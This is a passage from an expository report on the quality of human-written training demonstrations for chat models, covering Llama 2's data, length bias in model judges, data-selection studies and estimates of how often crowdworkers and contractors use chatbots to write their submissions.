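Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the writers, and tested the idea on chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The players made different mistakes, so the vote cancelled many of them out. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

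A vote works less well when writers share a shortcut. Suppose 30 percent of demonstrations open with "Great question!" and the other 70 percent are divided equally among ten different openings, at 7 percent each. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "Great question!" rises to

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 10 \times 0.07^2} \approx 65\%$$

and near zero the model uses it every time. Lower temperatures therefore suppress a minority habit if the majority agree on something else, but amplify it if the others all write differently. The inference datasets and the copied sample questions suggest that many writers do find the same shortcuts.

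Training on preference comparisons can also change the share. If the last step of InstructGPT's training, with its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, reached its optimum, the odds of a one-liner would become

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

where Δ is how much higher the reward model scores the full answer and β is the strength of the penalty. If Δ/β is 3, the share of one-liners falls from 30 percent to about 2. But the outcome depends on what the people making the comparisons notice. If they don't mind a stock opening, Δ is zero and it stays at 30 percent. If they find it friendly, so that Δ/β is −1, its share grows to 54 percent.

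### Meta's experience with Llama 2

Most of the evidence so far comes from research datasets. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model, is one of the few in which a company describes how the demonstrations it bought from vendors turned out. Meta began with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too poor for training a chatbot. It set aside millions of these examples and had its vendors' annotators write new ones, usually both the request and the answer. The results improved notably, and Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 new examples.

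Even these demonstrations varied in quality. Models trained on data from different vendors and platforms performed markedly differently, though the paper gives no figures. It also says that annotators write in very different ways, and that a fine-tuned model learns this variety, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". This is the same effect as in the one-liner calculation, described by people who had seen the data. They did not publish what share of the demonstrations was poor, or whether the cause was haste, lack of skill or unclear instructions.

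Before they stopped collecting written answers, the researchers compared 180 of them with the fine-tuned model's answers and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. A good imitation should be about as good as a typical demonstration, and would win about half of such comparisons even if every writer had worked hard. The result therefore doesn't show that the writers did badly, but it gave Meta little reason to keep paying for answers that its model could match. Meta moved its annotators to preference comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

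The paper gives two further reasons for this change. The first is that people vary less when they compare answers than when they write them. The second is that a model trained on demonstrations is limited by the skill of its best annotators, whereas people can recognise an answer better than any they could write. The chess results show that this limit isn't absolute, since a model sampled at a low temperature can outperform everyone it imitates, at least when their mistakes differ.

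According to the paper, the worst answers gradually disappeared as training on comparisons went on. The evidence is a chart of reward-model scores, which the training is designed to raise, so it does not independently show that people would see the same improvement. When annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the helpfulness reward model matched their choice 80.7 percent of the time. When they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, it matched 54.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. This suggests that the training can remove one-line answers, which are easy to tell from full ones, more readily than fluent answers written to a template, which may seem nearly as good as the alternative.

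Later training also changed how temperature affected Llama 2. Its answers to factual requests stayed nearly the same at higher temperatures, while its creative writing still varied. Raising the temperature would therefore do little to break a formula that the model learned for factual answers during this training.

Developers sometimes introduce formulaic answers themselves. To make Llama 2 safer, Meta generated answers to risky requests using templates for each type of risk, then trained the model on the results. When the original answer was good, the templated version could be worse, because the model gave vague, general warnings. Meta kept a templated version only if its safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

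### Whether longer answers make better demonstrations

If short answers teach a model to be unhelpfully brief, choosing the longest ones might be an easy way to improve a dataset. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 answers. They compared this model with models trained on three other sets: the whole of Alpaca, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest, and LIMA, which has 750 answers from online forums and similar sources and 250 that researchers wrote by hand.

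With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the longest answers won 72.4 percent of comparisons with the full-Alpaca model and lost 15.2 percent. It won 67.7 percent and lost 15.8 percent against the model trained on GPT-3.5's choices, and won 46.3 percent and lost 28.3 percent even against LIMA. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest answers a middling score, so selecting by length gave a different set of examples from selecting by GPT-3.5's scores.

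The judge may favour long answers because of their length. The full-Alpaca model wrote 86 tokens on average and the longest-answers model 225. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the number of different tokens in its answers. They also found that GPT-4 gave a lower win rate to a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data than to a 7-billion-parameter model whose training mixture included chatbot answers. Human raters, who judged whether each answer was acceptable by itself, favoured the larger model.

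Judges' preference for longer answers is hard to remove. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model that predicts which answer the judge would have chosen if both were equally long, and the corrected scores agree better with human opinion. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that a model's corrected score could still range from 23 to 29 percent depending only on the length the researchers asked for.

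The preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, because they often contain more information and a reader may want it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's win rate into desirability and the amount of information it contains.

Zhao and colleagues tested the objection in several ways. LIMA's model wrote answers of nearly the same length, 212 tokens, and still lost more often than it won. The researchers also prevented the other two models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which raised the full-Alpaca model's average to 199 tokens. It lost 66.3 percent of comparisons and won 17.4 percent. This test is not quite fair, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer is likely to ramble. In another test, with a different base model, they instead asked the full-Alpaca model to write several paragraphs. Its answers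 were slightly longer than those of the model it was compared with, but it still lost 56.3 percent of comparisons and won 23.2 percent.

People agreed with the judges, preferring the model trained on long answers to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0 percent of 425 comparisons. The researchers had told them to ignore length, though this may be difficult.

The judges' bias does not explain the whole result, but the benefit of length seems limited. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The longest-answers model won 3.16 percent of the time and the full-Alpaca model 2.74 percent, even though the longest-answers model wrote answers three times as long. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 training answers to improve their style and detail, the win rate nearly doubled to 6.00 percent, while the model's answers became slightly shorter. With a larger base model, LIMA did better.

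Answers in the full Alpaca dataset averaged 51 tokens, which is often too short for an explanation. The longest 1,000 averaged 257 tokens, and LIMA's answers averaged 531. The increase from 51 to 257 probably added content that users needed, while the increase to 531 had no clear benefit. But these sets also contain different requests. An answer may be long because someone asked for a travel itinerary, and a model can learn more from an itinerary than from a spelling correction.

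The experiment does not show that requesters should pay people to write more. A model wrote all of Alpaca's answers, so their length did not reflect human effort. A hurried writer facing a minimum word count can add general advice or use a chatbot, which makes the answer longer but not more useful.

### Recent work on data quality

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have continued to look for signs of a good training example. For models that reason at length before answering, *Select2Reason* (2025) compared the longest, middle and shortest reasoning traces in a dataset and adopted a rule of selecting the longest, which takes little computation. Other methods measure the model's own response to the data. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10 percent of a dataset beat those trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation, with several selection methods.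 The paper attributes this to redundancy and noise in the full set.

*MADS* (2026) tested how much of its method's success came from favouring long requests. A random sample with the same distribution of request lengths improved results by 2.28 percent on average, compared with 5.10 percent for the method's selection. So something besides request length mattered, though the test did not examine the length of the answers.

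Such results may not hold at the scale of commercial training. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. Many recent selection methods did worse than picking at random, and some got worse as the pool grew. One relatively simple method, based on the model's internal representations of the examples, did consistently well.

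In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different datasets. A dataset's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, was the best guide to its effect and often predicted results better than the dataset's resemblance to the test. But perplexity alone would be a poor way to detect low effort, because templates and clear, competent explanations can both have low perplexity.

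The quality of an answer also depends on the request. Djuhera and colleagues had a model rate every example in Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, and found that poorly worded requests tended to have worse answers in single exchanges. In longer conversations, a follow-up message often cleared up the confusion. A writer who invents both the request and the answer can therefore lower the quality of an example twice, by asking a vague question and then answering it vaguely. The researchers then selected examples for quality and variety of task, producing a mixture 14 percent smaller than Tulu 3 and 23 percent smaller than SmolTalk that matched or beat both on key benchmarks.

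Low effort also leads to mistakes, which may harm a model more than short answers do. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data that included incorrect answers. When only 10 percent of the data was incorrect, the model's accuracy and safety fell sharply compared with the original, which had been nearly perfect on the same tests. The researchers added the errors deliberately, and careless writers' errors may be more scattered and do less damage.

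## How often crowdworkers use chatbots to write

To estimate what share of submissions are chatbot-assisted, or what share of workers use chatbots to write, researchers have to rely on the text itself, records of how people typed, or what people admit. Their estimates for crowdworkers range from 1 percent to more than 80 percent. All of these estimates come from research tasks rather than from companies that sell training data.

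### Summaries on Mechanical Turk, June 2023

The first estimate dates from about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, about 400 words long, in at least 100 words. The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and their instructions did not mention chatbots. They received 48 summaries from 44 workers and had 46 left after removing duplicates.

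Existing detectors did not work well on such texts. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier. Its human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that crowdworkers had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. Its machine examples were 320 summaries of the same abstracts that ChatGPT wrote when given the workers' instructions. The classifier was right 99 percent of the time on summaries held back for testing, and 97 percent of the time on abstracts it had not seen in training.

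The classifier estimated the probability that ChatGPT had written each new summary. With a threshold of 50 percent, it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46 percent. With a threshold of 98 percent, it flagged 15, or 33 percent. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent reflects only this choice of threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 31 to 61 percent for the 46 percent figure and from 20 to 45 percent for the 33 percent figure.

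The researchers checked these results against a keystroke log, which recorded each worker's typing, copying and pasting in the form. Workers had typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier, which did not use the log, labelled all five as human at the stricter threshold. The other 41 included pasted text, which could have come from the abstract itself. But 13 of these shared no long passage with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of the 13, so the text in those 10 had probably come from a chatbot.

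Five typed summaries are too few to establish how often the classifier mislabels human writing as ChatGPT's. A classifier that wrongly flagged one human text in five would still label all five correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The human examples were also chosen from good summaries written several years earlier, and workers in 2023 may have written differently. On the other hand, the classifier could have missed workers who edited ChatGPT's text heavily or used another chatbot.

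### The same task on Prolific

On 3 July 2023, a larger team that included employees of Prolific and Microsoft repeated the task on Prolific, again without any instruction about chatbots. The version published in Communications of the ACM, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), reports a sample of 161 workers and estimates that models wrote about a third of the summaries. The preprint (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports the same percentages but a sample of 168. The team probably calculated one of the percentages, 33.3, from the larger sample, since it matches 56 out of 168 but no whole number out of 161. The difference in sample size is too small to affect the conclusion.

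The researchers trained a new classifier on 724 older human summaries and 1,440 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then used its output to estimate prevalence in three ways. The simplest was to count every summary with a probability above 50 percent of being written by a chatbot, which gave an estimate of 33.3 percent. This method counts a summary at 51 percent the same as one at 99 percent.

Averaging the probabilities avoids that problem. Three texts at 90, 60 and 30 percent then count as 1.8 model-written texts, not two. The probabilities first have to be calibrated, which means adjusting them so that, for example, about 70 percent of the texts rated at 70 percent are model-written. This method gave 35.2 percent.

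The last method corrects the count for the classifier's mistakes. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of model-written texts that the classifier flags, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. If the true prevalence is π, the flagged share *s* is

$$s = \pi d + (1-\pi) f \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{s - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose a classifier detects 80 percent of model-written texts and wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written ones. If it flags 35 percent of the submissions, the estimated share written by a model is (35 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 40 percent. This is higher than the flagged share because the classifier misses more texts than it wrongly flags. For the Prolific summaries, the corrected estimate was 35.4 percent, with a confidence interval from 27.8 to 43.0 percent.

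The correction depends on how accurate the two error rates are, and the researchers estimated both from their training data. If the false positive rate in the example were 15 percent instead of 5, the estimate would fall from 40 to 31 percent. Errors matter even more when chatbot use is rare. If only 1 percent of submissions were model-written, the classifier in the example would flag nearly 6 percent, and most of the people it flagged would have written their own text.

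The keystroke logs again support the classifier. It flagged 55 percent of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted, and 9 percent of the rest. If every flag in the second group were a mistake, and the classifier missed no chatbot-assisted summaries, the corrected share of summaries written with a chatbot would still be about 27 percent.

Three weeks later the team recruited another 720 Prolific workers for an experiment on preventing chatbot use. One of the nine groups faced no restrictions, and the researchers measured its chatbot use in three ways. The highest figure was two and a half times the lowest. The classifier's estimate was 27.6 percent. When asked afterwards, 15.8 percent of the group said they had used ChatGPT, and 10.9 percent left clear evidence, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in fragments of ChatGPT's web page.

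Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers who left such evidence admitted to using a chatbot, so asking people about a task they have just done seems to miss many users.

### People who have ever used a chatbot

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed about 800 Prolific users for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 34 percent said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that about a quarter of respondents did so sometimes and fewer than 10 percent very frequently. The researchers promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's eligibility for later studies. The most common reason people gave was needing help to express their thoughts.

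This 34 percent is almost the same as the estimate for the Prolific summaries, but the two measure different things. The earlier figure is the share of answers to one task that a model wrote, while this one is the share of people who have ever had such help. If a worker uses a chatbot for a fraction *q* of tasks, chosen at random, the chance of having used it at least once after *n* tasks is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

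With *q* at 1 percent and *n* at 40, this comes to 33 percent, so a third of workers could truthfully say they had used a chatbot even if chatbots had helped with only one answer in a hundred. Forty tasks is not many on Prolific, where 40 percent of the respondents had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours.

A newer survey, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), found lower figures. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues recruited 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They asked roughly a fifth of these workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3 percent of that group said yes.

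For the rest, the researchers used a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing themselves. Each worker sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some see three harmless statements, and others see the same three plus a fourth about AI. If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second's is 1.34, about 14 percent of the second group must have counted the extra statement. The actual estimate was 14.2 percent, which is not significantly different from the result of the direct question. Embarrassment therefore does not seem to have kept many people from answering the direct question honestly.

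The two surveys asked different questions, so chatbot use may not have fallen between them. Zhang, Xu and Alvero's respondents could say that they used a model sometimes, while those in 2026 had to answer yes or no, or decide whether to count chatbot use among the statements that were true of them. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to tidy a sentence might answer the two surveys differently. Some people also forget that they used a chatbot, and a list experiment cannot correct for that.

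### Copying, pasting and typing

Keystroke logs do not depend on people's memory, but they are easy to overinterpret. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied text, pasted text or did both on a page with an open-ended question. The preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), at one point describes up to 45 percent of submissions as evidently influenced by a model. Elsewhere it calls them only potential cases and presents the pilot as an illustration, and the published article keeps this more cautious wording.

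The 45 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of people who moved text to or from a chatbot, because some participants may have copied a phrase to look it up or translate it. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added checks for automated programs, 4.7 percent tried to copy or paste.

Pasted text can also come from a website. *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis* examined four surveys that asked people what they understood by terms such as "gene editing", or how acceptable a technology was. Of 3,771 participants, 837 gave answers that were at least half copied from online sources. The share ranged from 18 to 35 percent across the surveys.

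*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used stricter rules, with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each flagged person's keystrokes against the final text to see whether they could have typed it. About 9 percent had submitted text they could not have typed, even though the researchers had taken steps to deter chatbot use.

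This figure also includes answers from sources other than chatbots, such as websites or other people. The flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which suggests that some may have been answering through intermediaries. But the method would miss anyone who read a chatbot's answer on a second screen and typed it in.

Xu and Malkin surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and found a similar result on Prolific. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using a chatbot. By these rules, 8 percent of participants on Prolific had used a chatbot, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. Both groups took the same survey, and everyone had an approval rate above 98 percent.

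The counts were 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Because these samples are small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent on Prolific and about 70 to 93 percent on Mechanical Turk, but the gap between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance.

Of the Mechanical Turk accounts, 40.8 percent had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. A few people or groups may have been running several accounts each, in which case 83.7 percent is a share of accounts, not of independent workers. Some participants also seem to have answered at random. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8 percent said they had used a chatbot, while nobody on Prolific admitted it, and Xu and Malkin suspect that some of those who said yes had not read the question.

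### Chat histories matched with submissions

The most direct evidence comes from the second part of Sehgal and colleagues' study. They asked Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week to donate their chat histories and, several months later, their records of work on Prolific. The records covered 712,930 submissions by 408 workers from December 2022 to February 2026. In 12,564 of these submissions, the worker had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing the task. The researchers then used a language model to classify, from the conversations, whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the work the task required. On 100 of these submissions, the model's labels matched a researcher's 88 percent of the time.

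Workers had used ChatGPT for 7,100 submissions, or 1.0 percent (confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3 percent). The rate showed no detectable trend over the three years. Yet 68.4 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, as one would expect if people who complete hundreds of tasks use it occasionally.

That 68.4 percent is hard to reconcile with the 11 to 14 percent in the researchers' own survey. In a follow-up, 63 percent of the people surveyed said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the donors, about 43 percent of all respondents would have used it for a study at some point (0.63 × 0.684). The donors may be unusual, since they averaged more than 1,700 submissions each. But many respondents probably also forgot a single use among hundreds of surveys, or did not think it counted as help.

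The 21 workers with the most ChatGPT-assisted submissions, about 5 percent of the group, accounted for 64.1 percent of all such submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions falls to 0.4 percent. The published figures imply that ChatGPT contributed to roughly one in 18 of the submissions from these 21 workers.

The 1 percent figure is a poor guide to writing tasks because its denominator includes every kind of Prolific study, and many collect only ratings or choices. The denominator also includes tasks that workers abandoned or were not eligible to finish. Of the assisted submissions, 57.5 percent involved free-form answers, which is about 0.6 percent of all submissions. If one task in ten required free-form answers, the rate among those tasks would be nearly 6 percent, and if one in twenty did, it would be over 11 percent. Sehgal and colleagues do not report how many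 studies required text, so the rate for writing tasks is unknown.

More than three-quarters of the donors used another chatbot at least monthly, and the researchers did not see those conversations. They also did not count cases in which ChatGPT only edited or translated an answer whose substance came from the worker, although a substantial rewrite of this kind is model-assisted writing. Both omissions make the study's figure too low. However, the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, which should make the figure too high for Prolific as a whole.

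The data also help answer whether people use chatbots more on longer tasks, which Xu and Malkin's small experiment left open. Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbot assistance was more likely in submissions that took longer and in those that paid more. People may use chatbots more when doing so would save them more effort, but a longer task also gives them more time to open ChatGPT, and using it may itself make a task take longer.

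Requesters approved payment for 99.6 percent of assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, the worker had shown ChatGPT an explicit ban on AI, and requesters paid for all 60. In the earlier crowdworker example, cheating was profitable on average as long as it added less than 1.5 percent to the risk of losing the account. On Prolific, cheating apparently adds almost nothing even to the risk of losing a single payment. Many requesters may not notice it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing model-written answers.

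### Programs that answer without a person

In 2026, researchers have also been looking for AI agents, programs that can complete a survey with little or no human involvement. Reports sometimes mix figures for agents with figures for chatbot help. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that people asking a chatbot for answers and agents taking part alone are different problems that need different evidence. One of the researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the debate, but the distinction is useful.

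Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, compared seven platforms using five tests, including typing patterns and instructions that only a program could see. They first gave the survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed at least one test. The failure rate was 6.0 percent on Prolific, 19.6 percent on Qualtrics's panel and 41.0 percent among workers recruited from Mechanical Turk through the company CloudResearch.

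If the tests catch every agent, the same correction formula gives an estimated share of agents of (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or 3.7 percent, on Prolific and 39.5 percent on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific result is not statistically distinguishable from that of the people tested in person. Some of the failures may have come from people who pasted in answers, so these figures may overstate the share of agents. They may also miss some chatbot help, because someone who reads a chatbot's suggestion and types it in could pass every test.

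A Prolific-funded study found even fewer agents. Its detection tool flagged under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Andrew Gordon, who led the study for Prolific, thinks the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because they showed poor comprehension, whereas modern chatbots outperformed people on the same survey. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

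### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the estimates of chatbot help. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted.

| Data from | Platform | Estimate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% | Summaries flagged by a classifier | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| July 2023 | Prolific | 33–35% | Summaries, estimated with a classifier | Veselovsky and colleagues |
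| 2024 or earlier | Prolific | 34% | People who say they have ever used a model for open-ended answers | Zhang, Xu and Alvero |
| 2025 or earlier | Prolific | 45% | People who copied or pasted anything | Rilla and colleagues |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | 9% | People who submitted text they could not have typed | Asher and colleagues |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | 8% | People flagged for copying and pasting, or who admitted use | Xu and Malkin |
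| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 84% | The same | Xu and Malkin |
| 2022–2026 | Prolific | 1% | All submissions by weekly ChatGPT users | Sehgal and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Prolific | 11–14% | People who say they have ever used AI for a study | Sehgal and colleagues |

Xu and Malkin's survey and both studies of agents found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific, but in the summer of 2023 the same summarising task produced similar estimates on the two platforms. Prolific may have become better at removing chatbot users since then, or honest workers may have left Mechanical Turk. The summarising task may also have tempted nearly everyone to use a chatbot, which would hide a difference between the two groups of workers. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its recent figures will matter less for new datasets.

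Chatbot use also depends on the task. A worker who has to summarise a medical abstract can paste the assignment into a chatbot and get a complete answer, whereas the drone survey asked for people's own opinions and a short answer was enough. Using a chatbot also saved time on the summaries. Prolific workers who admitted using one finished in 21.9 percent less time than those who did not, while suspected users in the drone survey were no faster. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at nearly a third, in line with the summarising studies.

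The 2023 estimate (a third of summaries) and the 2025 estimate (8 or 9 percent of participants) came from different methods as well as different tasks, and some of the 2025 participants had been discouraged from using chatbots. Methods based on the text itself tend to give higher figures. Xu and Malkin cite two other studies that looked for answers resembling a model's, which estimated that roughly 21 percent of focus group participants and 30 percent of open-ended survey responses involved AI. In the unrestricted group of summarisers, the classifier's estimate was about 17 points higher than the share who left clear evidence. The 2023 and 2025 results are about 25 points apart, so the difference in method could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

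Studies also define chatbot use differently. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who asked a chatbot to correct the grammar of one answer as a user, because they could not distinguish this from having it write the answer. Sehgal and colleagues could read the conversations and left such cases out. Light correction does little harm to a demonstration, since the ideas and most of the wording are still the writer's, but a complete rewrite replaces the writer's style with the model's even if the facts stay the same.

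### From research tasks to demonstrations

Writing a demonstration is more like the summarising task than like answering a survey. The assignment is a request to a chatbot, so the writer can paste it in unchanged and receive an answer in exactly the form the requester wants. The writer does not have to give personal opinions or memories, which a survey participant might feel dishonest about inventing. The task is also long, and chatbot assistance on Prolific was more common in longer tasks. The summarising studies' estimate of about a third is therefore a better starting point for crowdworkers who write demonstrations without supervision than the 1 percent for all Prolific submissions.

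The summarising studies are only a starting point, because they are more than three years old and their workers were told nothing about chatbots. Data vendors forbid chatbots, and some track what writers do on their computers. In the prevention experiment, asking workers directly not to use a chatbot and making it harder to do so cut the classifier's estimate of chatbot use to about 16 percent. Today's chatbots are much better, which makes them more tempting to use and their answers harder to recognise.

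For demonstrations, the concentration of chatbot use among a few workers could matter more than the average rate. A heavy chatbot user usually contributes only one response to a survey but may write hundreds of demonstrations. Suppose one writer in 20 uses a chatbot for every task and the others never do. A team of 40 writers, about the size of the one that worked on InstructGPT, would have two such writers on average, but would have none 13 percent of the time and four or more 14 percent of the time. Two developers who recruit in the same way could therefore end up with very different data.

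Heavy users can also produce more. If a chatbot cuts a four-minute task to one minute, as in the earlier example, a writer who uses it can complete four tasks in the time a colleague needs for one. Two such writers in a team of 40 would then submit 8 of every 46 demonstrations, or 17 percent, although they make up 5 percent of the team.

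## Chatbot use among people hired to train chatbots

Companies that sell training data have published nothing comparable to the studies of Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Outsiders know about chatbot use among these companies' workers only from interviews, leaked documents and the companies' own statements. Much of this evidence concerns people who rate a model's answers rather than people who write demonstrations.

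### OpenAssistant's volunteers

The clearest record for a set of demonstrations comes from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant. ChatGPT was already popular when they wrote these in 2023, and the organisers knew that some volunteers might use it. The guidelines prohibited pasting text from other sources "without editing", and added in bold that this included ChatGPT. Read literally, the rule allowed volunteers to paste in ChatGPT's answer if they changed a few words.

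The organisers banned users they caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleted their contributions. They also searched for telltale phrases, such as "as a large language model" or a mention of a knowledge cutoff in September 2021, and removed the messages that contained them. A volunteer could avoid this search by deleting the sentence with the phrase before posting. The search could also catch honest writers. The guidelines asked anyone answering a medical or legal question to warn that, as a language model, the assistant could be wrong, and a volunteer might have written "as a large language model" in that warning.

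Other volunteers reviewed the replies and voted them up or down. The organisers thought this helped remove generic text that a chatbot might have written. But the review form had no label for model-written text. Reviewers could mark a reply as spam or low quality, and the guidelines put accuracy and helpfulness first, so a good answer from ChatGPT would probably have passed.

The organisers acknowledged that these measures could not remove all of ChatGPT's text and that the data might need more filtering. They did not say how many users they banned or messages they deleted. Their account is good evidence that volunteers submitted chatbot answers, since organisers have little reason to invent a flaw in their own data, but it is not enough to estimate how many.

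It also shows that people use chatbots even when they earn nothing by saving time. Of 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 62 percent found the tasks enjoyable and 41 percent found them repetitive. Some who pasted from ChatGPT may have been bored, and others may have thought its answer was better than anything they could write.

The organisers did not object to model-written text as such. For one of their models, they combined OpenAssistant's conversations with five other datasets, and about 30 percent of the roughly 88,000 examples came from two sets of mostly model-written answers. A developer can leave out a labelled set like these to see what difference it makes, but cannot do the same with pasted answers hidden among human ones.

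### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Contractors on OpenAI's projects usually work through a vendor and can lose the job for using a chatbot. For the September 2026 article on these dismissals, Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors. According to one document, the projects can involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that the companies had caught "tons" of them. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

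None of this shows how often people use chatbots on these projects. In a group of 10,000, "tons" could mean 50 people (0.5 percent) or 1,000 (10 percent).

One document bars contractors who review other contractors' work from using AI, even for grammar or translation. It also bars them from using detectors such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable. Instead, reviewers should judge by the overall pattern of signs such as repetitive words, typical chatbot punctuation and work finished very quickly. They must not tell the writer why they are suspicious, since that would make it easier to hide chatbot use next time. But an honest writer who doesn't know the reason can't rebut it, so reviewers may seldom find out when they are wrong.

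Contractors also post suspicious examples in shared chat channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. This does not show how common chatbot use is, because people post only what they already suspect, and the colleagues who reply do not know who wrote the text.

Two of the three contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models on projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It did not say how many people it had removed or what counts as confirmation. The ban on detectors does not necessarily contradict Mercor's account. Mercor could run its own software while barring reviewers from using public detectors, or the document could come from another vendor.

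None of the jobs described in the article clearly involved writing demonstrations. On Project Lily, which Cox had described a week earlier, contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's answers, for example checking whether they flatter the user. Others review their colleagues' work. Cox does not say which task the dismissed contractor used AI for. A contractor who lets a chatbot write a critique and choose the rating deprives OpenAI of the human judgment it is paying for, but does not produce a demonstration.

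People who rate answers can also save effort without a chatbot. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Ratings from ChatGPT might have been more useful to those companies.

### Workers at Outlier

In June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that several whistleblowers had described chatbot use among people paid to supply models with conversation and tests. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post about model-written training data, quotes the article's opening, which calls the practice "seemingly widespread". A forum thread started by the user Infrapink reproduces parts of Sparkes's interviews with two workers, whom he calls Alice and Bob.

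Alice does not feel guilty about using ChatGPT for training tasks and says that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught. Others tell the chatbot to avoid em dashes and similar giveaways. If Alice is right, reviewers who look for these signs mostly find people who did not try to hide them. But Alice cannot know how many careful users companies have caught by other means.

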